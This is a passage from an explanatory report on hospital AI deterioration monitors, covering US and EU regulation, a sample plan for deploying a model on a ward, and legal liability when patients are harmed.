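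A separate reform of the device regulation could change this again. Trevino wrote in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* in September 2026 that the proposal would relax the risk classes of certain devices. RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's text. If the reform moved some monitoring software into the lowest class, that software would no longer need a notified body and could then also leave the AI Act's high-risk group.

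England differs because it already puts a safety duty on the hospital. Under the national standard DCB0160, a health service organisation that introduces an IT system has to appoint a clinical safety officer, list the ways the system could harm patients, and write a safety case before the system goes live. Someone has to sign the safety case, but this does not guarantee that the model has been tested well.

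### What binds a US hospital

The Joint Commission, a private body, accredits most US hospitals. Accreditation is legally voluntary, but hospitals commonly use it to show that they meet the conditions for Medicare payments, so few can go without it. The commission made alarm safety a national goal in 2014. From 2016, hospitals had to identify their most important alarms and set policies on suitable alarm limits, who may change the limits or switch alarms off, and who responds. They also had to train staff and check that alarms worked and could be heard. In January 2026 the commission replaced its safety goals with a reorganised set of National Performance Goals, which hospitals must now follow instead of the 2016 wording.

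The Joint Commission does not require hospitals to follow its AI guidance to be accredited. It published the guidance in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. They advise hospitals to set up a body that oversees AI, ask makers how they tested a product, test it locally, monitor it, train staff and share reports of safety problems confidentially.

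| Duty | Falls on | Binding in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| FDA authorisation of non-exempt devices | US makers | Yes |
| FDA guidance on AI over a device's life | US makers | No, still a draft |
| Reports of device-related deaths and serious injuries | US makers and hospitals | Yes |
| Joint Commission accreditation standards | Accredited hospitals | Yes, to stay accredited |
| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI guidance | US hospitals | No |
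| EU Medical Device Regulation | Makers selling in the EU | Yes |
| AI Act duty to support staff's understanding of AI | EU makers and hospitals | Yes |
| AI Act high-risk duties for medical devices | EU makers and hospitals | Not until August 2, 2028 |

### Putting a model on a ward

Suppose a hospital wants to add a deterioration model to a 30-bed surgical ward. The following plan is an example, not an official protocol.

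An analyst first runs the model on the ward's old records. The test should count only warnings that came before staff had acted, and report results separately for older patients and other groups the model might misjudge. To measure a sensitivity of about 60% to within 10 percentage points, the analyst needs records of about 92 deteriorations. A full 30-bed ward provides that many in five months if patients deteriorate on 20 of every 1,000 patient-days, or in 20 months if they deteriorate on 5 of every 1,000.

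Old records are tidier than live data, which can make a test on them misleading. The result of a blood sample taken at 06:00 may be recorded under that time even though it arrived at 07:30, so the test can give the model a result that staff did not yet have. The hospital therefore runs the model for two or three months without showing its scores to ward staff, while the IT team looks for late results, missing readings and patients assigned to the wrong bed. Someone outside the ward should still review the scores during this period, because a serious warning could concern a patient whom nobody else has noticed.

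The ward then chooses a threshold. An alert budget starts from the time staff have:

minutes of work per shift = patients × hours × alerts per patient-hour × minutes per alert

The home-care study described earlier, *The Clinical Utility of Traditional and Machine Learning Alarms*, gives rates for three systems. The next table applies them to 30 patients over a 12-hour shift, assuming ten minutes for each alert. A useful alert is one that led staff to change the patient's care.

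| System | Alerts per shift | Staff time | Useful alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits | 48 | 7.9 hours | 3.5 |
| Machine learning | 12 | 1.9 hours | 2.1 |
| NEWS | 2 | 18 minutes | 0.4 |

NEWS has the highest share of useful alerts but produces the fewest of them. A service with two hours to spare could handle the machine-learning system's alerts, but 20 minutes would not be enough. Several useful alerts may concern the same patient, so the last column does not show how many people were helped. Still, a hospital that sets its alert limit solely by what staff find comfortable could lose most of the useful alerts.

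Every alert then needs a named person to respond to it on every shift, so that nobody assumes a colleague will. At handover, the charge nurse can assign physiological alerts to each patient's nurse and technical alerts to a technician, and name someone to cover breaks.

An alert that nobody acknowledges might go to a second nurse after two minutes, the charge nurse after five, and the rapid response team after ten. If each of the first three people independently missed one alert in ten, all three would miss only one in 1,000. But a failed wireless network would silence all their phones at once, so the last message should travel by another route, such as a landline or a pager. The ward should test the chain at 03:00 on a Sunday as well as on a weekday morning.

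The log should record the readings the model used and when they arrived, along with the model version, the score and the threshold. It should also show who received the alert, when they acknowledged it and when someone reached the bed. The hospital has to save the readings as they were when the model calculated the score. If a nurse corrects a mistyped pulse an hour later and the system overwrites the old value, nobody can reproduce the score. Six months of logs may satisfy the AI Act, but the hospital may need them for longer because a patient can claim compensation much later.

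Drift checks test whether the model's performance has changed over time. The easiest is a monthly count of alerts. At the cutoff that Jang and colleagues preferred, the ward would expect about 58 alerts a month, and the count would usually vary by chance between about 42 and 73. A month outside that range is a reason to check whether the model version, the sensors or the mix of patients has changed. The real range is wider, because one patient can set off many alerts. The IT team can count missing readings in the same report.

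A steady number of alerts can hide a loss of sensitivity. The ward has about 18 deteriorations a month, of which the model should catch about 11. If its sensitivity fell to 40%, it would catch about 7, and the ward could easily mistake the drop for chance. Over three months, the model should catch 32 of 54 deteriorations but would catch only 22 at the lower sensitivity, a difference that is hard to blame on chance. A quarterly review of every deterioration is therefore more useful than a monthly one. Successful treatment can also make the model look worse, as explained earlier, so reviewers have to read the cases, not just the totals.

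Someone on duty also needs the authority to switch the alerts off. If the model suddenly flags half the ward at night, the charge nurse should be able to do this without waiting for a committee's approval. But if staff have come to rely on the model, switching it off without a replacement leaves patients less closely watched than before the hospital installed it. The hospital should therefore have a written plan for more frequent manual checks and for the extra nurses to do them.

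Finally, the hospital has to look for alerts that never arrived. The patient safety officer can review every cardiac arrest and unplanned transfer to intensive care to check whether the system sent a warning, who received it and what they did. The hospital should report suspected faults to the maker even when no one was hurt, and it can also report them voluntarily to the FDA.

| Step | Owner | When the owner has to act |
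|---|---|---|
| Test on past data | Data analyst and a ward doctor | Too few events, or poor results in one group |
| Silent running | IT lead | Late, missing or misassigned data |
| Threshold and alert budget | Ward manager and senior doctor | Workload over budget, or too many missed events |
| Named responder | Charge nurse on each shift | A patient or alert type has no name beside it |
| Escalation | Rapid response lead | A test alert goes unanswered |
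| Logs | IT lead, with the maker | Nobody can reproduce a past score |
| Drift checks | Data analyst | Alert count or sensitivity leaves its expected range |
| Switching off | Charge nurse at once, medical director afterwards | The alerts are plainly wrong or unmanageable |
| Incident reports | Patient safety officer | A death, serious injury or suspected missed alert |

### How many hospitals do these checks, and can small ones afford them?

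The best-known US figures come from a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals, which Nong and colleagues analysed in *Health Affairs* in 2025. About 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had evaluated a model's accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked it for bias. The survey relied on hospitals' own answers and covered predictive models of all kinds, not just those for patient monitoring. A hospital could answer yes after checking one model once, so regular drift checks are probably rarer than these figures suggest. Practice may have improved since 2023.

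Hospitals with higher profit margins and those in larger systems were more likely to test locally, which supports the complaint that small hospitals cannot afford to. Small hospitals also see too few deteriorations to test a model quickly, and a grant for a data analyst would not fix that. A hospital with ten beds and 5 deteriorations per 1,000 patient-days would need about five years to collect the 92 events in the example above, and by then it might have a different model.

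Several small hospitals could pool their records, although a model can do well across ten hospitals overall and badly at one of them. A larger partner could instead run the test on patients like theirs. Makers could also build the reports into their products, but a hospital would then depend on the company's own account of how well its model works.

The cost argument is much weaker for the rest of the plan. A small hospital can name a responder for each shift, send a test alert at night, count its alerts each month and review each cardiac arrest without a statistician. A hospital without enough staff to answer the alerts has a reason not to switch them on.

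## Who is legally responsible when a patient is harmed?

Many of hospitals' checks on monitoring software are voluntary, but a hospital that skips them may still have to pay damages if a patient is harmed and sues. As de Lazzaro and colleagues note, AI in intensive care has no legal autonomy, so a claim has to name a clinician, a hospital or a company, not the software.

### Three routes to a claim

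State law governs most injury claims in the United States, so the details vary, but the main routes to a claim are similar. *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (Mello and Guha, 2024) explains that a patient must usually show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that its conduct fell below the standard of care, and that this caused her injury.

A nurse's duty of care to the patients on her ward is rarely in dispute. The standard of care is harder to settle. Courts traditionally asked what other practitioners in the field usually do. In *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, Mello points to a 2024 restatement of malpractice law that bases the standard on what competent practitioners would do. The restatement is a scholars' summary that courts can choose to follow. Under this newer test, "It should be no defense that many other providers render similarly deficient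 care." If everyone on a ward silences yellow alarms without looking, a nurse who does the same might be excused under the older test but not under the newer one.

A hospital is liable for the negligence of its employees, so a patient who proves that a nurse was careless at work need not prove that managers did anything wrong. Many US doctors are independent contractors, and the hospital may not be liable for their negligence. A hospital can also be negligent itself, for example by giving nurses more alerts than they can handle. In *Ambrose v. St. Joseph's Hospital of Atlanta*, which Mello and Guha describe, patients accused a hospital of failing to update the software on a surgical microscope. They could sue for ordinary negligence, which is not subject to the extra requirements that many states impose on malpractice claims.

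A patient who sues the maker of a product usually relies on product liability law. She has to prove that the product was defective in its manufacture, design or warnings, and that the defect caused her injury. In most states, if she claims the design was defective, she must also show that a reasonable, safer design was available and that the injury was foreseeable.

### One patient, six possible faults

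In the invented case of the woman on morphine after bowel surgery, an alert brought a nurse to her bed in time. Suppose instead that nobody reaches her until the 02:00 check, by which time lack of oxygen has damaged her brain. The first five rows of the table give different reasons for the delay. In the last row, she was never in danger, but unnecessary treatment harmed her.

| What went wrong | Who would probably answer under US law | Evidence that would decide it |
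|---|---|---|
| The sensor showed 95% when her saturation was 88% | The sensor's maker, or the hospital if a nurse fitted it badly | The sensor, its raw signal, the maker's test results and complaint files |
| The alert never reached a phone | The hospital if its network failed, or the supplier if its update or setting blocked the message | Server and phone logs, records of recent changes |
| The model gave her a score of 24 when it should have been 34 | Possibly nobody; the maker if it hid a known weakness, or the hospital if it relied on the model too heavily | Saved inputs, model version, results in similar patients |
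| A filter suppressed the alert | The filter's maker, or the hospital if it chose an unsafe setting | The suppressed alert and its signals, records of who chose the setting |
| The nurse ignored a true alert | The hospital, for the nurse's negligence and perhaps its own | Acknowledgement times, the number of alerts that night, staffing |
| Staff gave treatment after a false alert | The clinician who gave it and the hospital | What staff checked at the bedside, the protocol, their recorded reasons |

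If the sensor read seven points too high because the patient has dark skin, its maker could hardly claim that the error was unexpected, since researchers and the FDA have warned of the problem for years. The maker could still argue that the device met the usual accuracy limit and that the hospital had seen the same warnings. If a message was lost, responsibility depends mainly on who controlled the part that failed. In the Philips telemetry fault, that was probably Philips.

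The low score is the hardest case. One miss does not prove a defect, because even a model that works as described misses some deteriorations. In a similar example from Mello's slides, a fictional tool called VitalSign checks 60 factors in each patient's record every 15 minutes and alerts the nurse if the risk of sepsis reaches 25%. It replaced a less accurate screening that nurses did at the start of each shift. VitalSign sends no alert for Mr. Park, whose vital signs were already unusual before he became ill, and he dies of sepsis.

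Mello leaves open who is responsible. The hospital looks most exposed to liability if it told nurses to stop the old screening without warning them that the tool might work poorly for patients like Mr. Park. It could reply that VitalSign catches more sepsis overall, which may be true but does not explain why it could not keep the old screening as well. In the bowel-surgery case, the hospital had kept its four-hourly checks and the nurse was following them, so a claim against either would be weaker.

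When a filter suppresses an alert, no clinician has a decision to make, so developers can't rely on their common argument that a clinician makes the final decision. A hospital that chose the aggressive filter described earlier, which hides a fifth of real events, would also have to explain why it accepted that risk.

When a nurse ignores a true alert, a record of hundreds of false ones that night helps explain her conduct but also counts against the hospital. The patient may not need to prove which was more at fault, since the hospital can be liable either way. A false alert is different because staff can check it before acting on it. Giving naloxone to a patient who does not need it can bring back severe pain, but a nurse who first examined the patient and recorded slow breathing would have a good defence. If a protocol required treatment based on the score alone, the patient could blame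 the hospital for that requirement.

### What courts have decided so far

Mello and Guha reviewed 803 US court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries from software, only some of them in healthcare. They found few that involved AI, and courts did not seem to distinguish it from other software.

*Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (2023) is the closest case to a monitor that fails to raise an alarm. Doctors used a heart-screening program that classified a young adult as "normal" despite a family history of congenital heart defects, and the patient died weeks later. The court allowed a trial on the claim that the doctors should have questioned the result or reached the right answer themselves. It dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the developer, partly because the developer's licence gave doctors the final decision.

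In *Seargeant v. Orthopedic Associates Medical Clinic*, someone made an error while reprogramming an infusion pump, and the patient received a lethal dose of morphine. The claim named doctors, a technician and the clinic. Mello and Guha describe four healthcare cases by name, and none involves a missed ward alarm or an AI monitor. Their review covers court decisions, so it would miss claims that hospitals settled privately, as most malpractice defendants do.

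*Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 opinion article reporting that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims for the health service in England, has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. This account does not identify the AI systems, so the claims may not involve patient monitoring.

### Why a patient with a real grievance may lose

Courts disagree about whether software is a product. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, a court upheld a claim that a drug-management program's defective interface led doctors to believe they had scheduled medication when they had not. But in a case outside medicine, another court dismissed a design claim because it did not consider algorithms to be products. Even when a court accepts that software is a product, a patient must show more than that it gave a wrong answer. Mello and Guha found that patients struggle unless they can identify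 the specific flaw and explain how it caused the error.

Federal law can also block a patient's claim, which is known as pre-emption, but the protection it gives a maker depends on how the device reached the market. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court barred most state-law claims about the safety of devices with premarket approval, although a patient may still sue if the maker broke a federal requirement. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it had allowed claims over a device cleared through the 510(k) route, because that review was for equivalence to an older device rather than safety. Most AI-enabled devices are cleared this way, so pre-emption should be a smaller obstacle for patients harmed by ward software than for those harmed by a high-risk implant.

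Contracts can shift the cost of patient harm from the maker to the hospital. Mello advises hospitals to negotiate over disclaimers that push liability onto users, according to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. Mello and Guha suggest that developers pay for errors in the model's output and hospitals pay for poor deployment or misuse. Such a clause normally settles whether the developer or the hospital pays, and does not remove the patient's right to sue. But *Sampson* shows that a licence can also weaken the patient's claim against the developer. A small hospital that buys a standard product may have little power to change the terms.

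Missing logs can make it impossible to show where the failure occurred. Mello advises hospitals to record why staff accepted or rejected the model's advice, in addition to keeping the technical records described earlier. A hospital may hesitate to keep a complete log because any unanswered alerts in it are evidence against the hospital. But without a log, the hospital cannot show that the model sent no alert. If it destroyed records that it had a duty to keep, a US court may let a jury infer that they would have hurt the hospital's case.

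Even with perfect logs, the patient has to prove that earlier help would have changed the outcome. Suppose that prompt treatment would spare 70 of 100 patients like her from brain damage, while treatment at 02:00 would spare 20. Of the 80 patients harmed despite the late treatment, 50 (63%) would have escaped harm with prompt treatment, so she can say that the delay probably caused her injury. If prompt treatment would spare only 40 patients, the figure falls to 20 of 80, or 25%, and in many states she would get nothing. Other states allow claims for a lost chance and might award her a fifth of the full damages, because the delay cut her chance of escaping harm from 40% to 20%.

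Defendants can also cite the inconclusive trials of ward monitoring to argue that an alert would have made no difference. This argument is weaker when morphine has slowed a patient's breathing, because naloxone can reverse the effect, than when a complication has no quick treatment. HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* adds that so many parties, from data suppliers to clinicians, contribute to an AI-driven decision that it can be hard to tell whose error caused the harm.

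### Europe's new product liability law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* defines software as a product, which removes the doubt about its status. The directive applies to products that makers place on the market or put into service from December 9, 2026, so a monitor that a hospital bought in 2025 stays under the old rules. The original text said "after 9 December", but the EU corrected it in May 2026 to say "after 8 December".

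A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. When a product's very purpose is to prevent damage, as an alarm's is, courts must consider any failure to do so. Not every missed deterioration is a defect, however, because courts must weigh all the circumstances, including the maker's instructions and how it presented the product.

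Suppose the bowel-surgery patient is in Munich in 2027 and the model scored her too low. Once she shows that her claim is plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. If the maker fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if she shows that the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, or that an obvious malfunction caused her injury.

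Another rule could help patients most in cases involving AI. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the patient shows they are likely. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions, and it has a defence if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect.

The directive also limits several arguments that makers use in the United States:

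- A contract cannot exclude or limit the maker's liability to the patient.
- A nurse's mistake does not reduce what the maker owes the patient, although the maker may be able to recover part of it from the hospital.
- A maker that still controls its software cannot escape by showing that the defect arose after the sale, if an update or the lack of a necessary safety update caused it.

The directive doesn't normally cover a hospital that uses a system it bought, so a patient has to sue the hospital under national negligence law. But the directive's definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, which might cover a hospital that builds its own deterioration model. A hospital that substantially modifies a model without the maker's consent might also count as a manufacturer. The rules require commercial activity, and courts may have to decide whether a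 public hospital's use of a model qualifies.

Every EU country must write the directive into national law by December 9, 2026, and many will be late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed three countries that had finished by late summer: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Twelve had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no publicly known progress.

Some countries have since moved forward with new product liability laws. The German parliament voted on its law on October 8 (Hausding, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026), and a press release confirms that it passed (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that the German rules will cover apps, software and AI from December 9. In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed a law that would start on January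 1, 2027 (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026). Austria had no government bill before parliament on December 4 (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

A patient generally cannot enforce an EU directive directly against a private company, so someone harmed in a country that has missed the deadline may have to rely on the old law. Judges must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as they can. The rules will also differ a little between countries. Reed Smith notes that Germany lets makers use the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, while Finland does not.

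In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have helped people harmed by AI obtain evidence and prove causation in negligence claims, including those against organisations that use AI. According to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commission withdrew it in 2025 to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. EU law therefore helps a patient prove a claim against the maker of a monitor, but not against the hospital that set its threshold.

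Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new AI liability law in October 2026. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules. But the Act does not itself provide compensation for injured patients, and its high-risk duties for medical devices are not yet in force. In Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Brando Benifei, a Socialist member, discusses the gaps that the withdrawal left, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the chain of companies behind an AI system.

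### How jurors judge clinicians who disagree with AI

Because there are so few real cases, researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented ones. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) asked 2,000 US adults about a doctor whose patient was harmed after the doctor accepted or rejected AI advice. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults and extended it to 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. In Germany, court-appointed experts rather than juries have the most influence on malpractice decisions.

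Each participant read one of four versions of a case about chemotherapy for ovarian cancer. The AI recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and the doctor either followed the advice or gave the other dose. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision. The US ratings are easier to understand when grouped by the dose that the patient received:

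| Dose the doctor gave | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

Agreeing with the AI raised the doctor's rating for reasonableness by about 0.4 points, whichever dose the doctor gave. The AI therefore worked somewhat like a second opinion, but rejecting it still left the doctor with a defence, since every average was above the midpoint of 4. The effect was weaker among German laypeople, at 0.3 points for the standard dose and less than 0.1 for the other. German doctors gave higher ratings overall, but they too rated rejecting standard advice (5.31) as less reasonable than accepting it (6.03).

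A missed finding is closer to a missed alert. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes an experiment in which 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged. When the radiologist read the scan only once, already knowing the AI's result, nearly 75% of jurors thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care. The figure fell to 53% when the radiologist read the scan both before and after seeing that result. The radiologist missed the bleed in both versions, so the jurors were responding to how the scan was read.

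Earlier experiments by related teams fit this pattern. *Fault Lines* (Garris, 2025) reports that people saw radiologists as more culpable for missing something that AI had found. Jurors were less inclined to blame the radiologist when they learned the AI's error rate. A hospital could defend a ward nurse by telling the jury that only one in eleven of its model's alerts was correct, but the patient's lawyer could then challenge the hospital's decision to buy the model.

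Real verdicts are probably harder to predict than these results imply. The participants read a short text online, while real jurors hear opposing experts and argue with one another. None of the experiments involved a nurse, who may have a minute to decide while caring for several other patients. Still, the results suggest that a nurse who dismisses an alert is less likely to be held liable if she first examines the patient and records her reason for dismissing it.

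The same attitudes could lead clinicians to follow advice they think is wrong. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, warned that radiologists who fear blame for disagreeing with AI may order extra scans and tests, which worry patients and raise costs. On a ward, the equivalent would be calling the rapid response team for every alert. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* argues that the law should not push clinicians to act this way, because negligence depends on what a person could reasonably understand and act on, which a model's better average record does not determine.

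### Does collecting data at home create a duty to watch it at night?

A clinic that reviews home readings from 09:00 to 18:00 on weekdays leaves 123 of the week's 168 hours uncovered. Suppose one of its patients, a man with heart failure, wears a sensor that sends an oxygen saturation reading of 84% at 02:00 on a Saturday. On Monday morning, a nurse finds the reading and learns that he has died.

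*The Unfinished Ecosystem* (Ajagbe, 2026) points out that a clinic could, in principle, have acted on every reading it collected, and argues that nobody has resolved what this means for liability. Under general US negligence principles, receiving data probably does not oblige a clinic to watch it around the clock. What the clinic promised matters more. If its leaflet offered "24-hour monitoring", the man had good reason to think someone would call. If staff clearly explained the monitoring hours and told him to call an ambulance when he felt breathless, the clinic would have a much better defence.

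The harder case is a clinic that never told the patient when staff look at the data. A patient wearing a continuous sensor can easily assume that someone is always watching, and may delay calling for help as a result. A court could also ask why software that could recognise a dangerous reading did not at least send a message to the patient's phone. The clinic might reply that automatic messages frighten patients with false alarms. That is a fair concern, but it does not excuse failing to explain when staff check the readings.

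Ajagbe, who works for the Texas company Safeguard Medix, cites interviews in which rural doctors worried about their liability for continuous data when they have few staff and may have nobody on duty at night. AI that sorts alerts does not remove this worry. If it ranks a dangerous reading last, Ajagbe argues, the developer, the institution that configured it and the clinician who relied on it share responsibility. Ajagbe wants professional standards for how quickly staff should respond to each class of alert. Such standards would protect clinics that meet them, but requiring round-the-clock responses could force small services that help patients during the day to close.

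### Who should pay?

One position is that clinicians should remain responsible. Japan's health ministry took this position in 2018, according to *Legal liability of physicians and new governance in the AI era*, by treating AI as a tool and leaving the final diagnosis to the doctor. The best argument for it is that a clinician can examine the patient and has a strong reason to question the software if she will be held responsible for the result. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper from a surgeons' society, notes that surgeons are already responsible for the decisions they make while delivering care.

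But a nurse cannot question an alert that a filter has hidden. She could also be blamed for following a bad model or ignoring a good one. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* warns that the risk of blame for ignoring a good model will grow as accurate tools become part of normal care.

Others would hold makers liable for any harm their systems cause, even if the makers were not careless. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the European Parliament, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, whose manufacturer has to pay for the damage. Makers know most about how their systems work and can fix a fault for every hospital at once. They can also spread the cost through their prices.

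A deterioration model differs from a charger in that some of its misses are unavoidable. If a maker had to pay damages for every miss but faced no penalty for the time nurses waste on false alerts, it would have reason to recommend a lower alert threshold. Lowering the threshold of the Korean model described earlier from 29 to 15 would catch more deteriorations but triple the number of alerts. Strict liability for makers could therefore worsen alarm fatigue, unless courts held them liable only when a model failed to perform as promised.

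*Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* favours a strict form of liability shared by several parties. A patient could then make one claim without working out whether the sensor, network or model had failed, and the defendants would divide the compensation among themselves. Fixed shares, however, can discourage repairs. If a maker pays a third of every loss, a repair that costs $1 million and prevents $2 million of harm saves the company only about $670,000, so it has a financial reason not to make the repair. Dividing the compensation by fault avoids this problem but means the defendants must settle which part failed, though they at least have the logs and can afford experts.

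No-fault compensation pays patients without requiring proof of who was to blame. New Zealand does this for many treatment injuries, and the EU directive lets countries use compensation schemes when a defective product has caused harm but nobody can be held liable. Patients could get money sooner, and nurses might report near misses more freely if a report could not lead to a lawsuit against a colleague.

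A no-fault compensation scheme would still have to separate harm caused by poor monitoring from harm caused by the illness, which is often the hardest part of a court case. It could also weaken the incentive to prevent faults, since careful and careless hospitals might pay the same. Charging more to hospitals and manufacturers with worse records would restore some of that incentive, but the scheme would then have to investigate who was at fault.
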